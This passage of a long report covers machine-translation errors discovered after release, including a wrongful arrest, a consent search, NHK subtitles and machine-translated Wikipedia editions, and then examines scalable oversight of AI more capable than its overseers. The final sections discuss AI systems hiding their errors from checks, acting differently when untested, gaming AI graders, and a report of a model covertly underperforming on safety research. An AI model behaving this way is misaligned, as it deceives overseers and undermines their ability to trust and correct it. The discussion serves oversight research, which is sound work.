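A hospital that considers even this too intrusive could keep a small random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, and delete the rest once the clinician has signed the note. It could then measure how often its scribe is wrong, but patients who discuss the most sensitive matters would probably refuse most often and be underrepresented. Patients whose recordings were deleted would still have no way to prove that a note was false.

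## How errors come to light after release

A patient can dispute a false medical note only after reading it, and a mistranslation stays in use until someone notices it. In the best-documented cases, the person who noticed the error was rarely the one who had decided to rely on the output.

### An arrest over "good morning"

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer. His Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture seemed to confirm the translation, and Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement.

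Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 over a mistranslated Facebook post that said "good morning". Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post and that the police realised their mistake only while interrogating him. Most of the detail comes from Haaretz. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that the police confirmed the mistaken arrest and release but would neither confirm nor deny the rest. Facebook apologised for the translation.

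The officers could have shown the original post to an Arabic-speaking colleague before the arrest. They found the error quickly because they had arrested the one person certain to know what the post meant. If they had put his name on a watch list instead, he would have had no chance to correct them. Organisations that act on translations without telling the people concerned will probably discover few of the translation errors.

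### Consent through a phone app

In December 2018, a Pennsylvania state trooper stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only a few words of English. The two men passed a phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. The app left some of Carmenates' answers untranslated and translated another partly as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper then used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said "si". The trooper pointed to a duffel bag, had him open it, and eventually found about 39 pounds of marijuana.

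The trooper testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers. But his patrol car had recorded the conversation, so the court could hear long replies in Spanish followed by a few words of meaningless English. In the Cruz-Zamora case, the Kansas court had no record of what the app had displayed.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021), the state's Superior Court ruled that Carmenates had not validly consented to the search. It criticised the trooper for asking to "see" the bags rather than to "search" or "look inside" them. Even a perfect translation would have carried that ambiguity into Spanish, so testing the translation app would not have revealed the problem. The trooper also had a Spanish consent form in the car but never offered it.

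The ruling came three years after the stop. A lower court had excluded the drugs in 2019, a Superior Court panel had reversed that decision in 2020, and the full court then withdrew the panel's ruling and reheard the case. In another Pennsylvania case, a federal court also found that a driver had not consented through Google Translate but upheld the search on other grounds, according to *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*.

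These errors came to light because the defendants had a reason to challenge the searches. If Carmenates' bags had held only clothes, he would probably have driven on, and nobody would have listened to the recording.

### NHK's Chinese subtitles

On 10 February 2025, an employee of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, noticed an error in the Chinese subtitles during a news stream. They called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, by their Chinese name, Diaoyu. NHK ended its AI subtitles in all nine languages that day. It then reviewed the previous week and found similar cases within the past four days, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

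The service had been in full operation since April 2020. *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that English subtitles were made from the programme's audio and then translated by software. An error could therefore enter at either step. NHK had labelled the subtitles as automatic translations that might be incomplete, but it still found the wording unacceptable. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and said the broadcaster urgently needed its own AI translation system, according to *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

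The name "Diaoyu" was wrong because NHK uses Japan's name for the islands. By the usual measure of faithfulness it was hardly an error, since "Diaoyu" is the ordinary name in China and viewers would have known which islands the report meant. A quality score would probably not have penalised the word, and a translator unfamiliar with NHK's rules might have approved it. A list of forbidden terms would have worked better, because once a Chinese reader had supplied the characters for "Diaoyu", a simple program could have blocked them in every broadcast.

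NHK also had a reason to act fast. Six months earlier, an outside staff member had said in a Chinese-language radio bulletin that the islands belonged to China. A director resigned over it, and Inaba gave up half his salary for a month, according to *NHK Director Resigns over Chinese Staff Member's Controversial Comments*. An equally serious mistake in the Ukrainian subtitles might have taken longer to find.

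### Disaster aid and asylum claims

Translations by paid human translators also need a second reader. In 2022, after a storm damaged villages on Alaska's west coast, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent Alaska Natives disaster-relief information that *AI and Endangered Languages* calls unintelligible. A contractor in California had supplied the text. Yup'ik speakers at KYUK, a local public radio station, found that it consisted of unrelated phrases, including one about going hunting and bringing back nothing. FEMA dropped the contractor, which returned its fee. Any Yup'ik speaker shown a single page before printing would have spotted the problem.

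Asylum seekers may learn of an error only after it has damaged their case. Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan who had told US officials that she went through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to place other people with her, and a judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A volunteer translator later found that software had changed "I" to "we". An interpreter who read the English statement back to her in Pashto before she filed it could have caught the error. Accounts like this come mostly from translators who help applicants, so they leave out cases in which nobody reread the original.

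### Wikipedia in languages its editors cannot read

Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, and volunteers can publish in any of them without proving that they know the language. An editor who pastes in a machine translation is deploying AI output, and a small edition may have nobody to check it.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia began in 2003 and grew to about 1,500 articles. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of them. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, discovered this when he took over the edition about four years before the report. He deleted most of its contents, but new machine translations kept arriving.

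Wehr asked Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, to close the edition, and its Language Committee agreed on 12 September 2025. The committee wrote, in a statement reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early translation programs and more came from Google Translate, and the committee feared it would misrepresent the language. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

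Nearly 20 years passed before someone with both the knowledge and the authority cleared out the pages. Greenlandic speakers could have recognised the nonsense, but they had little reason to visit an edition that was useless to them, and the committee noted that people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude to the project.

Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained uncorrected machine translation. These figures are estimates by volunteers and journalists, and an uncorrected translation may still be good.

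Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Wikimedia approved the Wikipedia edition in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, in January 2026, after 16 years in the Incubator. The edition had lain dormant there until volunteers revived it with training and community organising. An edition has to show that speakers want it before it can leave the Incubator. This requirement delays the launch but makes it more likely that someone will be there to spot a bad article.

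### When AI learns from faulty pages

Bad articles can make later translations worse. Developers train AI systems on Wikipedia pages, and in a low-resource language those pages may be a large part of the text they can find. If the pages contain invented words and English sentence patterns, a system may learn them as normal usage. Another editor may then use that system to write more articles.

MIT Technology Review cited a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text for some translation systems in languages such as Yoruba and Shona. If Wikipedia supplied half of a system's training text and 40% to 60% of that half was uncorrected machine translation, the errors would be in a pool making up 20% to 30% of the training text. The real share could be lower, because developers filter their data and machine-translated articles may be short. But a filter that only identifies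 the language may well accept fluent nonsense, and a better filter needs reliable examples of the language to train on.

Faulty pages can also distort tests. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimate that language models have affected about 1% of Wikipedia's text in certain categories. They warn that if this text gets into translation tests based on Wikipedia, scores may rise and model rankings may change. A system could score well by resembling the machine that wrote the reference translation. They also note that chatbots that look up Wikipedia pages to answer questions could become less reliable.

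Their 1% is much lower than the estimates for small editions, but it measures traces of language models, while those estimates count articles that people copied from any translation program. Neither measures how much worse an AI system becomes after training on such pages.

### The 2026 dispute over paid translations

Large Wikipedia editions have more editors to notice problems. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. In early 2026, editors of the English edition found that some of these translations contained material the originals did not support, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles*. A draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that did not mention the family. An article on France's 1879 Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated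 sources.

Ilyas Lebleu, one of the editors, checked the first few translations on a list and found errors in them too. This was more informative than complaints because nobody had picked those articles for being bad.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, defended the project in *Ten thousand translated articles* under his Wikipedia username, 7804j. He argues that in the most serious case, the translator added content rather than only translating, and that the AI draft made this bad decision easier to miss. Either way, readers see a claim that looks sourced but was never in the original.

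The pace of the work may have contributed. OKA advertised a job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with 5 to 20 articles expected each week, depending on length. At 40 hours, that leaves two to eight hours per article. OKA's evaluation in late 2025 covered 119 articles and 1,068 hours of work, about nine hours per article. Those articles may have been longer than usual, and Zimmermann says OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota. He acknowledges that unusually high output was sometimes an early sign of trouble. A manager can notice high output without reading either language.

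The editors did not ban the project but decided to block any OKA translator who receives four warnings in six months for content that its sources do not support and then makes the same mistake again. Editors may then delete everything the blocked translator added, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA now requires translators to have a second AI model compare each finished draft with the original.

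On 20 March, editors voted 40 to 2 to ban using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copyediting and some translation. Anyone who translates with AI must know both languages well enough to spot problems, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The rule covers the English edition, which has plenty of people to enforce it. Since October, editions in every language have warned editors who paste in text containing hidden traces of a chatbot, but the warning does not check whether a translation is correct.

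### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

Zimmermann says that people have flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for problems of this kind, and that systematic faults would have led to mass deletions. But the number of flagged articles depends on how many people check as well as on how many articles are wrong. Editors would flag 50 articles, or 0.5%, if 1,000 contained a false citation and they caught one in 20, or if only 50 did and they caught every one.

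A translation error becomes a published incident only if someone notices it, recognises translation as the cause and tells a journalist, a court or a database. This is easier for someone who has a lawyer or works for a broadcaster than for a patient who has just left hospital with a confusing sheet. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, an October 2026 blog post, still opens with the Facebook arrest of 2017. This shows how few cases become well known, but it is almost no evidence of how often translation fails.

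Incident databases have these same gaps because they rely heavily on news reports. Their summaries also need checking. For example, the summary in the OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* (2025) is AI-generated.

### Monitoring after release

A hospital that sends out machine-translated sheets should first give recipients a way to report problems in their own language. A Somali sheet could carry a phone number with a Somali greeting, where families who prefer speaking to writing can leave a message. An interpreter should handle the messages, because the system that mistranslated the sheet may also mistranslate the complaint. Staff should also record problems that interpreters and patients mention in passing, since many people will tell a nurse they know about a problem but never make a formal complaint.

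The original should appear beside the output. A patient who reads no English can then show both versions to a bilingual relative or pharmacist, and a phone interpreter can compare them immediately. On a website, a link to the original may be enough. The Facebook arrest shows that people may not check the original even when it is available, so staff also need a rule requiring them to check it before acting on a translation that could harm someone.

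A label in the recipient's language should identify the text as a machine translation and include whether a person has checked it and whom to ask about anything that seems odd. Readers cannot tell from the label which sentence is wrong, and the hospital is still responsible for checking the translation. On public pages, a label that software can read would also help AI developers leave machine translations out of their training data.

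Recipients won't complain about errors they cannot see, so the hospital should also have a qualified reader check a random sample of released sheets every week. Suppose it sends out 200 Somali sheets a week and a system update leaves 10% of them with a critical error. For the table, we assume that the reader catches 80% of the faulty sheets in the sample and that 2% of families who receive a faulty sheet report it.

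| Method | Chance of finding a faulty sheet within one week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 33% | 80% |
| 5 sheets sampled a week | 34% | 81% |
| 10 sheets sampled a week | 57% | 96% |
| 20 sheets sampled a week | 81% | more than 99% |

Checking five sampled sheets would reveal the problem about as fast as complaints from all 200 families. By the end of the fourth week, though, about 80 families would have received a faulty sheet. Sampling limits how long a fault lasts but does little for the people affected before anyone finds it.

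Re-testing can catch some faults before they reach anyone. The hospital keeps a fixed set of passages, including its riskiest instructions, with translations that qualified readers have approved. Its contract should require the vendor to announce any change of model, so that staff can run the set through the new version before using it. Staff can also run the set every week in case the vendor fails to announce a change. A program can show which translations have changed, even if nobody on the staff reads Somali, and a qualified reader then checks only those. Some systems vary their wording from one run to the next, so a change does not always mean a new model. If many translations change at once, the hospital should stop releasing unchecked text until a reader has checked them.

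Finally, the hospital needs a way to recall and correct what it has sent. For every sheet, it should keep the English original, the translation, the date, the system version and the patient's name. If a reader finds that the system turns "hold" into "keep taking", staff can search the originals for "hold" and find every family that may have received the same error. An interpreter should phone those families, starting where the mistake is most dangerous, and explain what was wrong. A corrected sheet sent without explanation could leave a patient with two sets of instructions and no way to know which to follow.

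Someone on duty must also have the authority to switch the system off. NHK could do so within a day because its viewers still had the English broadcast. A hospital needs approved templates and interpreters ready before it can do the same. The Wikipedia editors' rule is a useful model for handling sheets already sent. Once staff find a pattern of serious errors, they should treat every sheet from that version of the system as suspect until a qualified reader has checked it.

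A recall works less well for public text. Wikimedia can take down Greenlandic pages, but it cannot remove the copies that AI developers have already made.

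## Lessons for overseeing AI that is more capable than its overseers

A nurse with a Somali discharge sheet has to accept or reject work that the nurse cannot judge. A manager is in much the same position when an AI agent writes more code than anyone will read. AI safety researchers study the general problem as *scalable oversight*. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Researchers call it "scalable" because they hope the methods will keep working as AI systems improve.

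How well an overseer can check AI output depends greatly on what the overseer already knows. Like the nurse who knows what the English sheet says, the manager knows what the code is supposed to do and can test the result against that. Someone who asks an AI system whether a new drug will work gets an answer in plain English but has nothing to compare it with, much like the doctor who has a typed note and no recording.

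### Practising on tasks that somebody can mark

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that researchers practise on tasks where one group of people knows less than the model and another group knows more. The less capable group supervises the model, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and the researchers use the more capable group's judgments to check how well that worked. This is called *sandwiching* because the model sits between the two groups in ability.

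Translation was one of Cotra's examples. Researchers would first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both. They would then try to match its quality using feedback from people who know only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other. Bilingual people could grade both results. Cotra expected the monolingual supervisors to need help from other models, for instance to explain unfamiliar terms, and to need ways to split a hard judgment into smaller ones.

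Cotra excluded tasks with a simple automatic measure of success. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but it can learn from wins and losses without anyone judging the moves. Translation has no equivalent of a win or loss to learn from. Cotra also wanted methods that do not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, since those methods would not help with the next subject.

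The experiments with physicians and with English-speaking neighbours came close to half of this design, because people who could not read the translations made decisions and bilingual people had the answers. In the Spanish experiment, the question-and-answer table raised the share of right decisions from 65.9% to 76.5%. If the bilingual annotators' judgments count as 100%, the table closed about 31% of the gap:

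(76.5 − 65.9) / (100 − 65.9) = 0.31.

Neither experiment trained a translation system on those decisions to see whether it would improve. That would be a harder test because participants with the table still approved 31% of the bad translations, so training would have rewarded the system for some of its errors.

Sandwiching also assumes that the model has an ability that ordinary training fails to bring out. This may be true of current models in Spanish. But the machine translator that Seattle Children's Hospital tested in Somali seems to have lacked the ability to translate well, in which case better supervisors could not have brought it out.

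### When nobody can reward the right answer

The problem is harder when nobody knows both languages. Christiano (2020), in *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem*, imagined having plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between them. A language model trained on this text becomes fluent in both. Predicting Klingon well requires picking up a good deal of what it means, so in some sense the model has learned enough to explain a Klingon sentence in English. Christiano asked how to train it to do so as well as it can.

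The usual method is to have people compare two outputs and train the model towards the one they prefer. Here they would be comparing two English translations of a Klingon sentence without knowing any Klingon. They could choose the translation that read better or seemed more likely, but they could not reliably reward the correct one.

In another method, debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one model translates the Klingon word "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success". The evidence is faint hints spread over many sentences, and to use any of those sentences, the models would first have to agree on its other words. They might also be unable to present the evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker cannot list all the texts and conversations that taught them the exact sense of a word.

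Christiano was concerned about any knowledge that a model has absorbed from data and cannot justify step by step. For example, a model might predict that a business plan will make a lot of money without being able to explain why. Owners who ignore the prediction may lose out to competitors, but if they follow it, they can judge the model only by results. A system trained on measured results may learn to distort the measurements. Hiring experts helps while the model's knowledge comes from people, but not once the model has discovered things that nobody knows.

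Christiano offered a "vague hope" rather than a solution. A second model, the helper, would explain Klingon phrases to a person, who would then try to predict the next word of a Klingon text. Training would reward the helper when the person predicted well, and the person would later use the same helper to judge translations. One reader objected that the helper could give the next word away. If the word was Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could describe the passage as being about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, even if it wasn't. Christiano had acknowledged that the scheme depends on favouring helpers that explain over helpers that merely predict, and that nobody had a credible way to do this.

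Hospitals can find Somali translators but lack the time and money to have them check every sheet. The Klingon argument matters more for scientific or commercial judgments that no human expert could assess.

### Four checks and their counterparts

The checks that deployers use on translations resemble methods for overseeing other kinds of AI work.

| Check on a translation | Counterpart in AI oversight | What it needs | Main weakness |
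|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Consistency test | Two answers that ought to agree | Both can contain the same mistake |
| Question-and-answer table | Cross-examination | Someone who knows some of the right answers | Nobody asks about the part that is wrong |
| AI judge | AI reviewer | A reviewer that makes different mistakes | Shared blind spots |
| Planted errors | Audit with known faults | Someone who can create realistic faults | Real faults may be of a kind nobody imagined |

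An overseer can test an AI forecaster's consistency by asking for the chance that a factory will open by June and, separately, the chance that it won't. Answers of 70% and 60% fail the test because they add up to more than 100%. Answers of 70% and 30% pass, though both may still be wrong. As with back-translation, the more often the system is wrong, the weaker a pass is as evidence that its answers are right. The share of errors that back-translation catches can't be assumed for other consistency tests, so overseers have to measure that share for each kind of task.

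One theoretical argument suggests that consistency tests should work on long texts. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) imagine a separate adversary for each paragraph, who knows the correct translation and tries to mistranslate the paragraph while keeping the whole text plausible. One adversary might change "turtle" to another word undetected, but over enough text the adversaries' changes will clash, and only the correct translation will remain consistent. The argument relies on the adversaries being isolated, which suggests splitting a task among copies of a system that cannot see one another's work.

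A consistency test loses much of its value if developers train a system to pass it. A translation system rewarded when its back-translations match the original text could learn to hide the original wording in its translations, much as Babelfish did by accident with "tit for tat".

Cross-examination is most useful when the questioner knows what the answer should be. The nurse knows that the driving ban lasts 48 hours, and a manager can ask an AI agent which customer records it deleted and compare the answer with the instructions. Neither could settle the meaning of "qapla" by asking, because they could not check the answer.

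AI reviewers need a control like one that translation researchers used in 2025. The researchers compared leading AI judges with a program that never saw the source text, and the program matched or beat them on single passages. An overseer can similarly remove the results from a scientific report and ask the reviewer to assess it again. If the verdict stays the same, the reviewer was probably not using the results. Developers can also end up training a system to please its reviewer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says OpenAI's newest model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where that may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one user's assessment, but it fits what happens to translation systems tuned to a quality score.

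Auditors can test any reviewer, human or machine, by planting faults. For example, they could remove the control group from a sound experiment and see who notices. Human auditors should also reach their own verdict before they see the AI reviewer's. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), native speakers of Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean decided whether each translation had met a requirement before they could see the AI judge's decision. About 35% of the material in each language went to all of that language's annotators, so the researchers could also measure how much the annotators agreed.

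### Translating whales

Sandwiching is impossible for a translator of whale calls, because nobody knows what the whales mean. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that uses only the English output:

1. Split a recorded exchange into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn separately.
3. Shuffle the translated turns and ask a language model whether the original or the shuffled order reads more naturally.
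4. Repeat this with other orders and count how often the original wins.

With *k* turns there are *k*! − 1 other orders, and the score is

(orders that read less naturally than the original) / (*k*! − 1).

In one invented example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive. She objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the young whale says it was fifty, and she agrees to go after ten more. These four turns can be arranged in 23 other orders. If the original order reads better than 21 of them, the score is 21/23, or 0.91. A translator that invented every turn without regard to the calls would average 0.5, since the original order would be no more sensible than any other.

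A single conversation is weak evidence. If the turns are unrelated inventions, the original order is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of the 24 possible orders, so it will score 0.91 or more one time in eight. Over 100 such conversations, the average would seldom exceed about 0.56 by chance.

The researchers tested the method on languages for which correct translations exist. Fifteen language models translated Wikipedia articles from low-resource languages and texts in ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had designed to be unlike human ones. The shuffle scores correlated highly with scores based on reference translations. Reading the English alone would not have been enough to judge the translations. In one example, a text in Santali, an Indian language, has three fluent English versions, one about a religion, one about a railway and one about children and wild animals. A reader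 who doesn't know Santali and has no reference translation cannot tell which is genuine.

The test can give a perfect translator a failing score. Paradise and colleagues give the example of cows that keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?" Shuffling those calls changes nothing, so even a correct translation scores about 0.5. Many other animals may also convey a complete message in each call. For such animals, the researchers suggest comparing translations with observations such as where the animals are or whether they are feeding.

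A high score shows only that some information from the source has survived. A translator that got the dates in a biography right and invented everything else would still produce paragraphs with a natural order. If the ward's discharge sheet said "keep taking the blue tablets" instead of "stop taking the blue tablets", the sentence would still fit in the same place. The method is therefore better at detecting wholesale hallucination than critical errors.

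The usual alternative is to play sounds to animals and watch how they respond, which can harm them. Paradise and colleagues calculate that this may be unnecessary at first. Under their assumptions, if an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback experiment, a translator trained on observations alone would have an error score (from 0 to 1) within about 0.05 of one trained through many playback experiments, for a quarter of the money. That is a small loss when even a rough translation is not yet possible. They accept that experiments could become worthwhile once translators are right about 90% of the time, and a hospital needs a translator at least that accurate.

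### Proofs that a computer can check

People can know that a mathematical proof is valid without being able to follow it, if a computer has checked it. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, authors write both the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a program tests every step against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that work with Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026.

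The formal statement may still not express what mathematicians meant, because Lean's conventions can differ from a textbook's. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the author has declared the numbers as natural numbers, which cannot be negative.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are harmless because they make it false and therefore impossible to prove. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. A formal version that didn't exclude the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on would be false, and Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally limits a claim to numbers that are both above 4 and below 3, the claim is automatically true because there are no such numbers.

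Checking the formal statement means checking that it correctly translates the informal claim. This is much easier than checking a discharge sheet, because the statement may be only a few lines long, however long the proof is, and many mathematicians can read both versions. No human needs to read the proof itself.

Nobody has formally defined when a Somali translation means the same as the original, so hospitals cannot use software to verify a whole translation. They can use it to check small parts, such as whether the numeral 48 appears in the translation. A company can similarly have software prove that a program meets a written specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what the company wants.

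### How well AI judges research

No proof checker can verify a decision about which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error was about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

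The answer key was hard to make. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, a researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgments they were strongly confident in. The final test used only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, so it leaves out the closest decisions.

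Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

In a comment on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which ideas worked, so the labels record only the researchers' preferences. A model with better judgment than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Better judgment is unlikely to explain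 the models' low scores, though, because a good judge would not change its answer when the proposals swapped places.

AI does much better when the work shows whether an idea was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished physics problems with verifiable answers. Many of the problems would take a world expert about a day, and GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the set right. These tests differ from TASTE in ways other than feedback, so they do not isolate the effect of feedback.

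Anthropic researchers built AI agents to fix known safety faults in models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result and tried again. The researchers called this work comparatively safe to automate because fixes were judged by a benchmark rather than a fallible person. But repeated attempts to raise a score can exploit weaknesses in the benchmark, as they do with translation metrics, so the fixes need testing on measures the agents have not seen.

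### Where the comparison breaks down

Translation systems make mistakes, but they do not try to get them past the reader. A system that did could defeat back-translation by restoring the original meaning every time. Suppose that 7% of Spanish sections contain an error and the system hides all of them, while back-translation still raises false alarms on 20% of the correct sections. Then 8.6% of the sections that pass will be wrong:

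0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.80) = 0.086.

A section that passed would be slightly more likely to contain an error than one chosen at random. Sampling would also become less reliable, because 300 clean sections are good evidence only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Overseers cannot rule out that a more capable system behaves differently when untested. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a deployed model that silently did worse at safety research than it could have.

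A hospital that distrusts all its software can still pay someone who reads Somali to check the output. TASTE shows how much less certain the answers become when even the experts are guessing. If the work is beyond any expert, there may be nobody who can check it.

Translation errors are also usually local. A wrong dose on one sheet can kill a patient, but it does not alter the other sheets, and staff can trace and recall the faulty one. The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows that these errors can still spread when developers train new systems on them. An AI system that helps to design or test its successor could pass on its faults more directly, and its overseers might then rely on the successor to find those faults.

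### Useful practice or false comfort?

Cotra's case for practising on present-day tasks is partly practical. Researchers would learn how to choose and train human judges, how to combine their judgments and which tools help them. They would also meet serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Alignment is not solved* gives another reason for optimism. Claude took over more and more of the research work at Anthropic during 2025, including nearly all the coding, and the essay predicts that further automation will be gradual enough for safeguards to develop alongside it. It also warns that fuzzy tasks, such as those that require research taste, could become a bottleneck.

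Translation is a good place to practise overseeing more capable AI because it offers hundreds of languages, real consequences and independent people to grade the work. Researchers could develop a method with English speakers supervising French translation, then apply it unchanged to Somali and have Somali translators grade the result. That would test whether the method meets Cotra's requirement that it work outside the subject it was designed for.

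The opposing view is that success on such tasks could make people trust methods that will fail when it matters. A system trained on the approval of people who cannot judge its work learns to produce work that looks good to them. Bilingual people would discover this at the end of a sandwiching experiment, but nobody would in Christiano's Klingon case, where the supervisors would have the same high approval figures as if the method had worked.

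Both views are partly right, because some findings transfer better than others. Those about people probably transfer best. English speakers rated explanations as helpful even though explanations led them to make more wrong changes than the other aids did, and a more capable system would presumably write more persuasive ones. The findings about software, both good and bad, transfer less well. Many of the failures in Somali came from systems that knew the language poorly, so a stronger system might not repeat them. The better results in Spanish came from systems with no incentive to hide their mistakes, and might not hold for a system that had one.
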